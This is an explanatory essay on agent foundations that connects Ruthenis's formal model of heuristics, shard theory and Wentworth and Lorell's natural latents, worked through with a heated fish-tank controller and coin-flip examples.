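# Natural abstractions as the objects that heuristics track and correct

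## An agent in a network of causes

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of agents, which are systems that take in information about their surroundings and act on those surroundings to pursue a goal. Much of what an agent does may come from heuristics, simple rules that check a condition and trigger an action when the condition fails. In 2022 Thane Ruthenis suggested that heuristics operate on objects rather than on the fine detail of the world. An object in this sense is a cluster of many small variables whose inner detail can be reduced to a short summary. On this account, a heuristic uses the summary to check the object's state and acts if that state is bad.

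The suggestion takes up only a few sentences of a longer essay, which mainly argues that any system under selection, whether an animal species, a neural network in training or a firm in a market, tends to acquire a model of its environment. Ruthenis offered the point about objects as an intuition, qualified it with "likely", and gave no proof. The point is interesting mostly because it connects two lines of work on different halves of the same problem.

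The older one is about abstraction. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed that the physical world contains subsystems for which everything relevant "far away" fits into a summary with few dimensions, and that these subsystems are the objects and categories people recognise. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he used the example of a water bottle on the table. It contains roughly a mole of particles (6 × 10²³), but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a hinged lid adds only a few more. He split the hypothesis into three parts. The first, which the word "natural" refers to, is that many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions people use, and the third is that they come mostly from information that stays relevant at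 a distance. Some parts could be true without the others, since a summary could carry everything that matters at a distance and people might still think in other terms.

The second line is shard theory, an account of human values that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed while Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes a value as a "shard", an influence on decisions that reinforcement has formed and that certain contexts activate. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds. This reinforces the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to spend the evening with the friend, and similar thoughts carry more weight in similar situations later.

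Ruthenis credited the shard theorists with much of the thinking and suspected that "heuristic" and "shard" name the same thing, but acknowledged not having checked this with them. If so, Wentworth's hypothesis could fill a gap in the definition of a shard. A shard needs a context to activate it, but the definition doesn't specify which features of the world make up that context. Under Wentworth's hypothesis, they could be natural abstractions.

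### The environment as a graph

Ruthenis's model starts from a causal graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces models of this kind to 1920s statistics, particularly the work of the biologist Sewall Wright, and notes that they predict what would happen if someone intervened in a system.

A node in the graph is one variable. An arrow from one node to another means that the first has a direct influence on the second; the first is then a parent of the second, and the second its child. Time moves in steps. At each step an update function computes the node's next value from its own present value and the present values of its parents:

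$$x_i^{t+1} = f_i\left(x_i^t,\; X_{pa(i)}^t\right)$$

Here $x_i^t$ is the value of node $i$ at time $t$, and $X_{pa(i)}^t$ is the values of its parents at that time. Unlike many textbook causal models, this one allows loops, because every arrow leads from one time step to the next. For example, two neighbouring patches of water can warm each other without paradox.

The running example is a heated fish tank. The water is divided into 100 small cells, and each cell's temperature is a node. Each cell's temperature equals the tank's temperature $T$ plus independent noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1°C. $T$ itself is not a node in this graph. A pump mixes the water, so heat added at one corner soon spreads through the whole tank. The tank also has a heater and a sensor that reads a few of the cells, say four. The fish do best at around 25°C, although their health also depends on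 food, disease and other factors.

Three groups of nodes matter to the agent, which in this case is whatever controls the heater:

- Observation nodes are the ones whose values the agent reads. In the tank they are the four cells under the sensor.
- Action nodes are the ones it can set, here only the heater.
- Reward nodes are the ones that determine its score, here the health of the fish.

At every time step the agent reads the observation nodes, sets the action nodes and receives a reward. At first it doesn't know the arrows, the update functions or which nodes the reward depends on. Strictly, the agent should be part of the graph too, since a controller is physical and could break or get wet. Ruthenis noted that one can add it as an extra node between observations and actions, but left it out as a needless complication. Leaving it out doesn't seem to affect the questions here.

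Setting a node is written do(...). *External Validity* (2015) describes the operation as replacing the equation that normally determines a variable with a constant and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that this erases every arrow leading into the node in the graph, and warns against confusing an intervention with an observation. Suppose an ordinary thermostat runs the tank's heater. Someone who sees that the heater is on can infer that the water is probably cold, because cold water switches the heater on. Someone who switches it on by hand learns nothing about the water's present temperature, because the arrow from water to heater no longer operates. The arrow from heater to water still does, so the water will get warmer in either case. In Ruthenis's model an intervention lasts only one time step, so an agent that wants the heater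 on for an hour has to keep setting it.

Actions also take time to have an effect. If the heater is a direct parent of a node, a change in the heater affects that node at the next step. With one intermediate node, the effect takes two steps, and the intermediate node's other parents interfere with it. To choose well, the agent must allow for that interference and for the interference at the following step. So the further the reward is from the action, the more nodes bear on which action is correct, and the agent must anticipate the later values of many of them. With a hundred cells of moving water between a heater and a fish, this calculation looks infeasible. But Ruthenis allowed that in some environments many of these influences cancel reliably, so a much smaller calculation gives the same answer.

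### What the agent knows

An agent that sees four cells out of a hundred has to work from an estimate of the rest. Ruthenis calls the estimate a world-model and defines it as a probability distribution over the states of the environment, given the agent's information:

$$M^t := P(X^t \mid I^t)$$

$X^t$ is the state of all the nodes at time $t$. $I^t$ is all the information the agent has at that time, including what it has learned about the graph and usually a record of past observations and actions.

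For example, suppose that before any reading the agent expects $T$ to be about 25°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C, and that both this uncertainty and the noise in the cells follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The four sensor cells now average 23°C. The agent's best estimate of $T$ drops to about 23.1°C, and its standard deviation falls to roughly 0.5°C. The best estimate for each of the 96 unread cells is also 23.1°C, with a standard deviation of about 1.1°C, most of which is the cell's own noise. If the agent later found that one of these cells was surprisingly warm, it should raise its estimate for all the others slightly, since a warm cell is some evidence of a warm tank.

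The world-model can start small. Ruthenis pictures it growing outwards from the observation and action nodes, adding their parents and children, then the parents and children of those, and so on. An agent can run such a partial model forwards to predict the next state, but each step loses the outermost layer, because the nodes there have parents outside the model and the agent cannot compute their next values. A model that covers more of the graph can therefore predict further ahead. It can also contain nodes that no sensor measures, such as the far corner of the tank or the health of the fish tomorrow, and a rule can respond to the estimated values of those nodes just as it can to a sensor reading.

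Ruthenis argued informally that a capable agent must have a world-model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result by another route. It considers agents that receive a goal, such as steering the environment into a particular state, and always perform within a fixed margin of the best possible. Any agent that manages this over a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of the environment, which the tank's controller cannot. It also requires competence at many goals, and a controller that only keeps fish warm might need much less of a model. The theorem does not settle whether an agent's rules track objects, since an agent could have an excellent model of all 100 cells and still use rules that respond to only one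 of them.

### Measuring information

We need four ideas from information theory to say precisely when a short summary can replace a hundred temperatures. Three fair coins are enough to explain all four. Suppose someone tosses coins A, B and C, then writes the results of A and C on one card and the results of B and C on another. Both cards show the result of C, and each also shows one result that the other doesn't.

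Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has two outcomes, each with probability ½, so its entropy is 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The first card has four equally likely contents, so its entropy is 2 bits.

Conditional entropy, written $H(X \mid Y)$, is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after learning $Y$. A person who has read the second card knows how C landed but not how A landed, so they still have 1 bit of uncertainty about the first card.

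Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

For the cards it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which comes from the shared coin. The measure is symmetric, so learning either card gives the same amount of information about the other. A value of zero means the two variables are independent.

Conditional independence means that two variables share no information once one knows a third. If someone knows how C landed, their remaining uncertainty about the first card comes only from A, and their remaining uncertainty about the second comes only from B. Those two coins are independent, so $I(\text{card}_1;\text{card}_2 \mid C) = 0$. The cards shared a bit before only because both depend on C.

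Learning the value of a badly chosen third variable can also make two independent variables dependent. The results of two fair coin tosses, A and B, are independent, so their mutual information is zero. But someone who knows whether A and B match can work out B from A, so the mutual information rises to 1 bit. Whether two variables are independent therefore depends on what one already knows.

The tank is like the cards, with the temperature $T$ in the place of the shared coin and the noise in each cell in the place of the private ones. Two cells share information, because both reflect $T$, and they share none once one knows $T$. The difference is that a card shows coin C outright, whereas a cell shows $T$ only through a blur. With the figures above, $n$ cells together carry

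$$I(T; n \text{ cells}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 4n) \text{ bits}$$

about the temperature of the tank. (The 4 is the variance of $T$, 2² = 4, divided by the variance of the noise, which is 1.) One cell carries about 1.2 bits, the sensor's four cells about 2.0, and the whole hundred about 4.3. Each bit halves the standard deviation of the agent's estimate, which is how four readings bring it down from 2°C to about 0.5°C. The other 96 cells would bring it down to 0.1°C. That is a real improvement, though probably not one that a fish would notice.

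### Which nodes does a rule respond to?

So far, the model doesn't require a rule to depend on $T$. In Ruthenis's set-up, a heuristic can respond to any subset of the nodes in the world-model. The heater could come on when cell 17 drops below 24°C, when cell 3 is warmer than cell 88, when an odd number of cells are above 25°C, or when the average of all the cells is low. The 100 cells have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, not counting the heater, the fish or any moment other than the present. Even a single subset allows a great many possible conditions.

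An agent that learns from reward cannot try every possible rule. Wentworth made a similar point on AXRP about how children learn words. There are so many ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that finding the right one by elimination would take vastly more examples than the one or two a baby needs. Something must therefore narrow the options before the baby sees any examples. This argument is persuasive, but it shows only that some restriction exists. The restriction could come from the structure of the world, as Wentworth thinks, or from quirks of the learner, in which case a different learner might learn quite different rules.

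In the tank, which of those 10³⁰ subsets will the controller's rules come to depend on? Would the rules of another controller, with its sensor in other cells and a different history of reward, come to depend on the same ones?

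## What a heuristic is in this model

Ruthenis's definition of a heuristic allows any of these subsets. A heuristic has two parts, a condition and an action rule, and both take their input from the world-model:

$$h = \langle\, do(A = g(M)) \;\mid\; c(M_s) = 0 \,\rangle$$

The vertical bar here means "if", so when the condition $c$ fails on the slice $M_s$, the agent sets the action nodes $A$ to the values that $g$ computes from $M$.

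- $M$ is the world-model over a stretch of time. It holds the agent's estimates for every node it models at every step in that stretch, which can include the past, the present and the future.
- $M_s$ is the slice, the part of $M$ that matters to the condition.
- $c$ is the condition. It returns 1 if the slice meets it and 0 if not.
- $g$ is the action rule, which computes what to do.
- $A$ is a set of action nodes, each at a particular time. These times can only be present or future, because an agent cannot act in the past.

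A heuristic need not have an action for every time step or every action node. Several heuristics can run at the same step, provided that no two set the same action node. A slice can span several moments, so there are far more possible slices than the 2¹⁰⁰ of a single moment. Ten moments of the tank's water give 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

Take the rule "if the water is below 23.5°C, switch the heater on". The tank's graph has no node for "the water", only the hundred cells, so the condition has to combine them. The slice $M_s$ is the agent's present estimates of all hundred temperatures, and the condition compares their average with the threshold:

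$$c(M_s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} E[x_i^{t_0}] \ge 23.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t_0$ is the present and $E[x_i^{t_0}]$ is the best estimate for cell $i$. The set $A$ contains only the heater at time $t_0$, and $g$ always returns "on". With the earlier sensor reading of 23°C, the average of all hundred estimates is about 23.1°C, so $c$ returns 0 and the heater comes on. Once the average reaches 23.5°C, $c$ returns 1 and the heuristic sets nothing. Switching the heater off takes either a second heuristic or a heater that goes off by itself when nothing sets it to "on".

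The world-model is a probability distribution, and the definition doesn't specify how $c$ should treat uncertainty. The condition above uses only best estimates. A more cautious condition could require a 95% chance that the water averages at least 23.5°C. If the sensor cells averaged 24°C, the best estimate for the whole tank would be about 24.1°C, which satisfies the original condition. But the chance that the water is warm enough would be only about 88%, so the cautious condition would fail and the heater would come on.

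### Objects and the chess grandmaster

Ruthenis introduces objects in a remark below the formula, not in the formula itself. The remark is that, intuitively, heuristics are likely to operate on natural abstractions, or on high-level models built out of them. The condition would check for a particular object and its high-level state, possibly across time. If that state is undesirable, or is changing in an undesirable way, the action rule would try to correct it.

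The tank rule matches this description because it reduces a hundred cells to one average and checks that. But a rule that depends on cell 17 alone, or on whether an odd number of cells are above 25°C, fits the formula equally well. The intuition is therefore a prediction about which heuristics a learning agent will acquire. *Value Formation*, a later essay by Ruthenis that extends the same model, still leaves proving that "heuristics" is a meaningful abstraction to future work. It suggests that the proof might be fairly straightforward in an environment with mostly isolated contexts, where an agent can do well in one context without considering the rest of the world.

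Ruthenis's example is a chess grandmaster, who has developed many heuristics that use only the part of the world-model about the current game, including the moves both players have made and may make next. One heuristic might recognise a particular sequence of the opponent's moves, perhaps including some not yet played, and match it to a memorised reply that counters the tactic. In the notation, the slice is the game so far and its likely continuation, $c$ fails when the pattern appears, the action rule $g$ looks up the reply, and $A$ is the grandmaster's next move or moves.

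The object in the grandmaster's case is a pattern over several moves, some of them still in the future, so it is harder to point to than a tank of water. Like the water's average temperature, it leaves out a lot of physical detail, such as the grain of the wood or exactly where a knight stands within its square. But chess is a convenient example because its rules fix in advance which details matter, and the tank's controller has no such rules to go by. The grandmaster example therefore illustrates the idea but does little to support it.

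In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis imagined a single heuristic for all of chess, which would extract data about the current game and compute a move. When a commenter questioned whether there would be just one, Ruthenis agreed that in practice there would be many. The definition doesn't limit a heuristic's size, so the number a player has depends partly on how we divide up their behaviour.

### From reflexes to forecasts

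In the simplest case, the heuristic uses only the present values of the observation nodes, $O$:

$$h = \langle\, do(A = g(O)) \;\mid\; c(O_s) = 0 \,\rangle$$

Ruthenis calls this an instinctive reaction. An ordinary thermostat, for example, switches the heater on whenever its sensor reads below a set temperature.

A reflex and a heuristic that uses the world-model can behave identically. If the agent has only its initial expectations and the four current readings, the average of its hundred estimates falls below 23.5°C whenever the average of the sensor cells falls below about 23.4°C. A thermostat with that threshold would switch the heater on at the same moments. The two differ once the agent learns something new, for example that one of the sensor cells is next to the heater and reads 2°C too warm. The agent corrects its estimates, and the heuristic responds to the corrected estimates without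 itself changing. The thermostat still uses an average that is half a degree too high, so someone has to adjust its threshold.

Another simple case also concerns only the present, but its slice contains nodes a few steps away from the observations. Ruthenis compares it to an image classifier, which receives pixels, infers the situation they show, and reports whether the node "dog" or the node "cat" has the value 1. The comparison is a little loose, since a classifier labels every image and has no obvious condition that must fail before it acts. In the tank example, an equivalent heuristic would respond to the estimated temperature of the far corner.

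The general case adds time. Ruthenis's summary of shard theory illustrates how one tendency might pass through all these stages. At first a child grabs a lollipop it sees. Later, the child knows there is a lollipop in the next room and goes to get it. Eventually a well-paid career may seem attractive because it would pay for a lot of lollipops. The condition and the action rule can remain fairly simple throughout, with most of the added complexity in the world-model.

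### How the action rule works

The definition also doesn't specify the form of $g$, and Ruthenis lists several possible forms. To compare them in the tank, suppose each cell holds a litre of water, the heater can deliver up to 200 watts, and the tank loses no heat. At full power, the heater then warms the water by 1°C in about 35 minutes.

- A constant ignores the world-model. The heater always comes on at full power.
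- A lookup table matches a few values in the slice to stored actions, such as 50 watts if the water is between 23°C and 23.5°C, 100 watts if it is between 22°C and 23°C, and 200 watts if it is colder.
- A more sophisticated algorithm reads some nodes and extracts the answer. It finds that the water is at 23.1°C and needs another 0.4°C, and sets the heater to full power for 14 minutes.
- A search tries out possible actions in the world-model and returns some that would make the condition true.

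Ruthenis considers the search the most important form and gives a formula for it. With the time indices simplified, it is:

$$g(M) = A \quad \text{such that} \quad c\big(run(M, A)\big) = 1$$

In this formula, $M$ covers only the past and the present, and $run$ predicts what will follow if the agent takes the actions $A$. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical. If the heater can be either on or off in each minute of the next hour, there are 2⁶⁰ possible schedules, more than a billion billion. Ruthenis noted that a realistic search would need efficient ways of guessing which actions are worth trying. Such a search might also cover only one part of the world-model, like that of a chess player who can plan well only in chess. Or the agent might have a single general search procedure that all its heuristics use, which would save memory.

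When $g$ is a constant, $c$ only determines when to act, but when $g$ is a search, $c$ also determines what counts as success. Ruthenis concluded that a heuristic of this second kind contains an implicit objective. In the chess example, the objective might be for the grandmaster to win the game, or just for the opponent's tactic to fail.

A condition that works well as a trigger can still be a bad objective. The tank rule requires only that the water be at least 23.5°C. A schedule that left the heater on for ten hours would heat the water to about 40°C and kill the fish, but it would still satisfy the condition. Under the formula, 14 minutes of heating is no better than ten hours. This problem doesn't arise with a constant that acts one step at a time, because the heuristic stops acting as soon as the water is warm enough.

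A heuristic's complexity can also be mostly in its condition. Ruthenis suspected that people have some heuristics with a very complex $c$ and only a lookup table for $g$. An example might be a parent who can tell from a slight change in a child's voice that something is wrong, and then always asks the same question.

### When the forecast depends on the action

Ruthenis admitted that the definition is technically incoherent. The world-model $M$ can include the future, but the future depends on what the agent does, which is the output of the heuristic. So the agent needs the output before it can compute the input.

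Suppose the water is at 23.8°C and, more realistically, loses half a degree an hour when the heater is off. The rule is to switch the heater on if the water will be below 23.5°C in an hour. If the agent assumes the heater will stay off, it forecasts 23.3°C and switches the heater on. If it assumes the heater will run at full power, it forecasts about 25°C and leaves the heater off. In both cases, the action contradicts the assumption behind the forecast.

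Ruthenis suggested two repairs. One is to use a placeholder future, which the agent computes by assuming it takes some default action or none. For the tank, the agent would always forecast with the heater off. The forecast is then wrong whenever the heuristic acts on it, but this is harmless because the agent only needs to know what would happen without the heuristic. The choice of default matters, because if the default were to leave the heater as it is, the heater would switch on at one step, the forecast would turn warm, and the heater would switch off at the next.

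The other repair is for the agent to forecast the result of a different heuristic's plan. For example, one heuristic might plan to replace ten litres of the water with tap water at 15°C, which would cool the tank by about 0.9°C. The temperature heuristic checks this forecast and adds some heating. This seems closer to how people plan, but two heuristics could keep correcting each other indefinitely, so the agent also needs a way to settle conflicts between them.

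Once the search has started, it avoids the difficulty because it uses only the past and present as input and generates its own candidate actions. A heuristic with a search therefore needs a repair only if its trigger involves the future.

### Heuristics on single nodes

*Value Formation* gives a shorter definition, in which a heuristic is a function from part of the world-model to some of the actions:

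$$h: M_s \to A_s$$

This merges the condition and the action rule. More importantly, the world-model is now itself a causal graph with nodes at several levels. Both "an atom" and "a spider" can be nodes in it, even if the environment contains only atoms. Ruthenis then assumes, informally, that each heuristic operates on a specific node or on a coherent set of nodes, perhaps one that represents a natural abstraction.

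In the tank example, the heuristic's condition under the original definition averages a hundred estimates itself. Under the later definition, the world-model may already have a node for the water's temperature, even though the tank's own graph has none, in which case the heuristic only has to compare one number with 23.5.

Ruthenis expected an agent to move gradually from separate heuristics to a shared world-model. Early on, each heuristic learns whatever it needs by itself, so a circuit that detects cats and a circuit that detects mice have nothing in common. But the presence of a cat affects the probability of a mouse, so an agent that pools this knowledge makes better predictions and ends up with a shared world-model. A commenter argued that sharing is also likely if learning favours simplicity, because an agent then shouldn't have five heuristics that each work out, in a slightly different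 way, whether the other side of the room is reachable. Ruthenis accepted that heuristics might reuse one another's machinery and would share a format for their inputs and outputs, but expected their inner workings to remain idiosyncratic. So even if every heuristic responds to a recognisable object, its internal computation could be very hard to understand.

The later definition makes the original intuition about objects an assumption of the model, so neither the definition nor the model's other conclusions can count as evidence for it. A node in the world-model may also correspond to nothing in the environment; for example, someone who believes in spirits can have heuristics about them.

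### Utility functions and shards

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, which lets an agent rank them all. The agent can compare water at 24.9°C with water at 25.1°C, or weigh a warmer tank against a higher electricity bill, but the function includes no instructions for reaching any outcome. The tank heuristic does include an instruction, but it only separates water that is warm enough from water that is too cold, so it treats 24°C and 30°C alike.

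The contrast is weaker for a heuristic with a search, because its condition works like a small utility function that covers one slice and has only the values 0 and 1. Ruthenis argued in *Value Formation* that a capable agent would be under pressure to combine such objectives into one, since separate heuristics can conflict and considering them one by one takes time. The commenter strongly disagreed and saw utility more as a way to measure trade-offs in particular contexts than as something an agent pursues everywhere. The definition of a heuristic is compatible with both views.

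Shards are more similar to heuristics. The entry *shard theory* on the forum LessWrong uses the term for artificial neural networks as well as for brains. The context that activates a shard corresponds to $c$ and its effect on behaviour to $g$, so it's easy to see why Ruthenis suspected that "shard" and "heuristic" mean the same thing.

A shard has a history of reinforcement by definition, but a heuristic doesn't need one. If an engineer writes the tank rule into a controller that never learns, the rule is still a heuristic in Ruthenis's sense. Also, CHAI describes a shard as an influence on a decision, whereas the formula for a heuristic sets the action nodes outright.

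Ruthenis was aware of some of this tension. Ruthenis considered whether a heuristic for folding a blanket should count as a value or merely as a skill, and settled on calling it a very weak value, which shard theory also seems to imply. Ruthenis also worried that people's heuristics keep changing as they live, unlike those of a network that has finished training. *Value Formation* suggests that "shard" might be the better word for such changing heuristics, and that it might be better to model them as traders than as functions over nodes. This would change the model substantially, because what a trader does depends on what the other traders are offering, so nobody could predict it from the state of one object alone.

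### Whether heuristics state anything

*Value Formation* also describes heuristics as implicit statements that a certain action in a certain situation correlates with higher reward. The agent acts out of a mindless tendency rather than because it knows the action will bring reward. But Ruthenis argues that selection gave the agent this tendency because the correlation is real, so the tendency contains knowledge about the environment.

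The commenter objected that heuristics reflect historical facts of this kind but are not statements of those facts. The correlation held, at best, in the particular situations where the agent received reward, and may not hold in general. Ruthenis asked in reply whether "evidence of historical facts of that form" would be a better description, which accepts most of the objection.

The formula supports the commenter's view, because it has no term for reward. Suppose the tank's owner replaces the tropical fish with goldfish, which prefer cooler water. The heuristic still connects a temperature to a heater, and it is still good evidence of what used to earn reward in this tank. It would now be false if it stated that heating cold water leads to healthy fish, but it makes no such claim. The world-model can be false, since an estimate of 23.1°C for the far corner is wrong if the water there is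 at 20°C.

Ruthenis still saw a reason to care about the knowledge behind a heuristic, and gave the example of someone resting at night in an unfamiliar forest. The person hears crunching nearby and is suddenly alert, without knowing why. If an animal then attacks, the person can work out what the reaction was good for and put it into words. Knowledge in that form has many more uses. The person can camp away from waterfalls, which would drown out an approaching animal, or warn a child who has never spent a night in a forest. On this account, the person infers the explicit knowledge from the heuristic afterwards.

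The dispute matters for the claim that heuristics track natural abstractions. If heuristics were true statements about the environment, one could expect them to refer to whatever it contains, but if they are traces of past reward, they could in principle respond to any feature that happened to coincide with reward, including cell 17. Anyone arguing that they respond to natural abstractions must then show that the water's temperature has some advantage over cell 17.

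## When a cluster of nodes has a natural summary

The water's temperature does have one advantage over cell 17's, in that a controller can estimate it from a sensor in any corner of the tank. Only a sensor in cell 17 gives that cell's exact temperature. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell built a definition of a natural summary on this kind of advantage. The definition grew out of Wentworth's earlier idea about which information survives over a distance.

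### Information at a distance

In Wentworth's first formulation, a summary of one part of the world keeps the information that is relevant far away and drops the rest. If $X$ is the nearby part and $Y$ is something distant, a function $f$ is a good summary of $X$ when

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

so that someone who knows $f(X)$ can predict $Y$ as well as someone who knows all of $X$. Suppose someone wants to predict how much the tank will warm the room over the next hour. They need $T$, but the hundred separate temperatures would hardly improve the prediction, because the differences between cells cancel as the water mixes.

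Wentworth's "telephone theorem" explains why so little survives. It takes its name from the game in which children whisper a message along a line. Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_n$ what the $n$th child hears. Each child hears only the previous one, so the information about the original can stay the same or fall, but never rise:

$$I(M_0; M_{n+1}) \le I(M_0; M_n)$$

The information about $M_0$ never rises from one message to the next and cannot go below zero, so it must level off, and the loss at each step shrinks towards zero. When a step loses nothing, $M_n$ and $M_{n+1}$ support exactly the same conclusions about $M_0$. Each child can then work out those conclusions, which no longer change along the line, so only perfectly conserved information survives over a long enough chain.

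For example, suppose the message consists of two fair coin tosses. Each child always passes on the first result correctly but gets the second wrong 1% of the time. The first result keeps its full bit of information about the original toss throughout, while the second carries 0.92 bits after one step, about 0.013 bits after 100, and about four millionths of a bit after 300.

The theorem describes the limit, but few everyday quantities are perfectly conserved. The tank loses heat to the room, so its current temperature predicts its temperature in five minutes well but next month's poorly. The function that extracts the surviving information can also differ from one link of the chain to the next. Wentworth and Lorell's later definition avoids both difficulties by comparing a few parts of a system directly and allowing for errors.

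### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers several parts of an environment, $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and a variable $\Lambda$ that an agent uses to explain how they are related. The variable is "latent" because the agent infers it rather than observing it directly. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent of one another once one knows $\Lambda$:

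$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_j P(X_j \mid \Lambda)$$

- **Redundancy:** one can work out $\Lambda$ from each part alone. There are functions $f_j$ such that $\Lambda = f_j(X_j)$ for every $j$.

Mediation means that $\Lambda$ includes everything the parts share, and redundancy means that it includes nothing else. Of the two cards from earlier, one showed the results of coins A and C, and the other showed the results of coins B and C. The result of C is an exact natural latent for them because both cards show it and they are independent once one knows C. The whole first card also mediates, but it isn't redundant because one can't work out A from the second card. A constant, such as the number 7, is trivially redundant because one can work it out from anything, but it doesn't mediate.

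In most real systems the conditions hold only approximately, so each has an error, measured in bits. With two parts, the mediation error is $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, the information the parts still share once we know $\Lambda$. The redundancy error for a part is $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains when we know only that part.

The parts can also be the states of one system at two different times. Wentworth and Lorell consider a system where some component of the state almost certainly stays the same between the two times, while everything else gets thoroughly scrambled. The conserved component is then an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. This recovers the main idea of the telephone theorem without an infinite chain.

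### Mediator determines redund

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies redundancy a "redund". Their central theorem, "mediator determines redund", is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts and $\Lambda'$ is a redund over the same parts, then anyone who knows $\Lambda$ can work out $\Lambda'$.

The reason is easiest to see with two parts. Suppose we know $\Lambda$. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so anything computed from $X_1$ is independent of anything computed from $X_2$. But $\Lambda'$ can be computed from either, so it must be independent of itself. Only a variable with no remaining uncertainty can be independent of itself, so $\Lambda$ has already settled the value of $\Lambda'$. In symbols:

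$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I\big(f_1(X_1); f_2(X_2) \mid \Lambda\big) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0$$

When the conditions hold only approximately, the doubt about $\Lambda'$ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

It follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator. It is a redund, so every other mediator determines it and must contain at least as much information. It is also the largest redund, because as a mediator it determines every other variable that one can work out from each part alone. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* gives the example of a die with an unknown bias. The bias is the smallest summary of everything in the first 1,000 rolls that is relevant to the next 1,000, and the most information that someone could calculate from either set of rolls separately.

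A natural latent is also unique up to relabelling. If two variables are both natural latents over the same parts, each determines the other, so they can differ only in how they label the same values, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If they are only approximately natural latents, knowing one leaves limited uncertainty about the other.

### Translation between agents

Wentworth and Lorell's main use for the theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models of the same environment may contain quite different latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent he uses. Their answer is that she can be sure exactly when hers is a natural latent, provided that three assumptions hold:

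- Alice and Bob divide the environment into the same parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- They assign the same probabilities to the states of those parts.
- Each agent's latent mediates between the parts, according to that agent's own model.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is the smallest mediator. Bob's latent is also a mediator, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because once he knows $X_1$ it has no uncertainty left and is therefore independent of $X_2$. He could also use $X_2$. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

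Suppose Bob remembers the temperatures of all fifty cells in the left half of the tank but has no concept of "the temperature of the water". We can still recover Alice's single temperature for the water, to the nearest degree, from his records with little error, but we can't recover his fifty numbers from hers. Translation works in both directions only if both latents are natural.

The theorem's assumptions are substantial. It doesn't apply to Bob if his model leaves some of the connection between the two halves unexplained. Alice's latent also has to mediate, since otherwise she could use a constant, which is a function of anything. The result establishes only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents over which parts of the world.

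### Why exact natural latents are rare

The two conditions have a history in information theory, which *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects to natural latents. Peter Gács and János Körner measured what two variables have in common by the largest variable that can be computed from either one alone. Aaron Wyner looked for the least information that a third variable must carry to make the two conditionally independent. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) notes that the two measures are equal exactly when the common part explains all of the dependence. An exact natural latent exists under the same condition.

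The three measures rarely agree. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* describes exact natural latents as "measure-zero" objects, meaning that a randomly chosen probability distribution has zero probability of containing one, and notes that 1% of noise is enough to destroy one. In the card example, suppose the second card records coin C wrongly 1% of the time. Gács and Körner's measure drops from 1 bit to zero, because every combination of the two cards is now possible and nothing on one card is certain to match anything on the other. Wyner's measure falls only to about 0.99 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. The result of C on the first card is still a good approximate natural latent, because it mediates exactly and the second card leaves only 0.08 bits of doubt about it.

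*Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) shows that two noisy copies of one quantity have no exact common variable except a constant. Each cell in the tank is a noisy copy of $T$, so the cells have no exact natural latent, and any useful one must be approximate.

Finding a summary can also be hard. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) proves that even computing the size of the smallest mediator is NP-hard, so no known method computes it quickly in every case. This is a worst-case result and doesn't imply that the tank's summary is hard to find. But a learner cannot expect to find a natural latent just by searching through all possible mediators, even where one exists.

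### Two thousand flips of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of an approximate case. Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because if Carol knew the bias, seeing the first batch would not help her predict the second. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

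Nearly all of this doubt comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. About 6% of the possible biases fall in that range, where the doubt is roughly 1 bit, so the doubt is about 0.06 bits on average.

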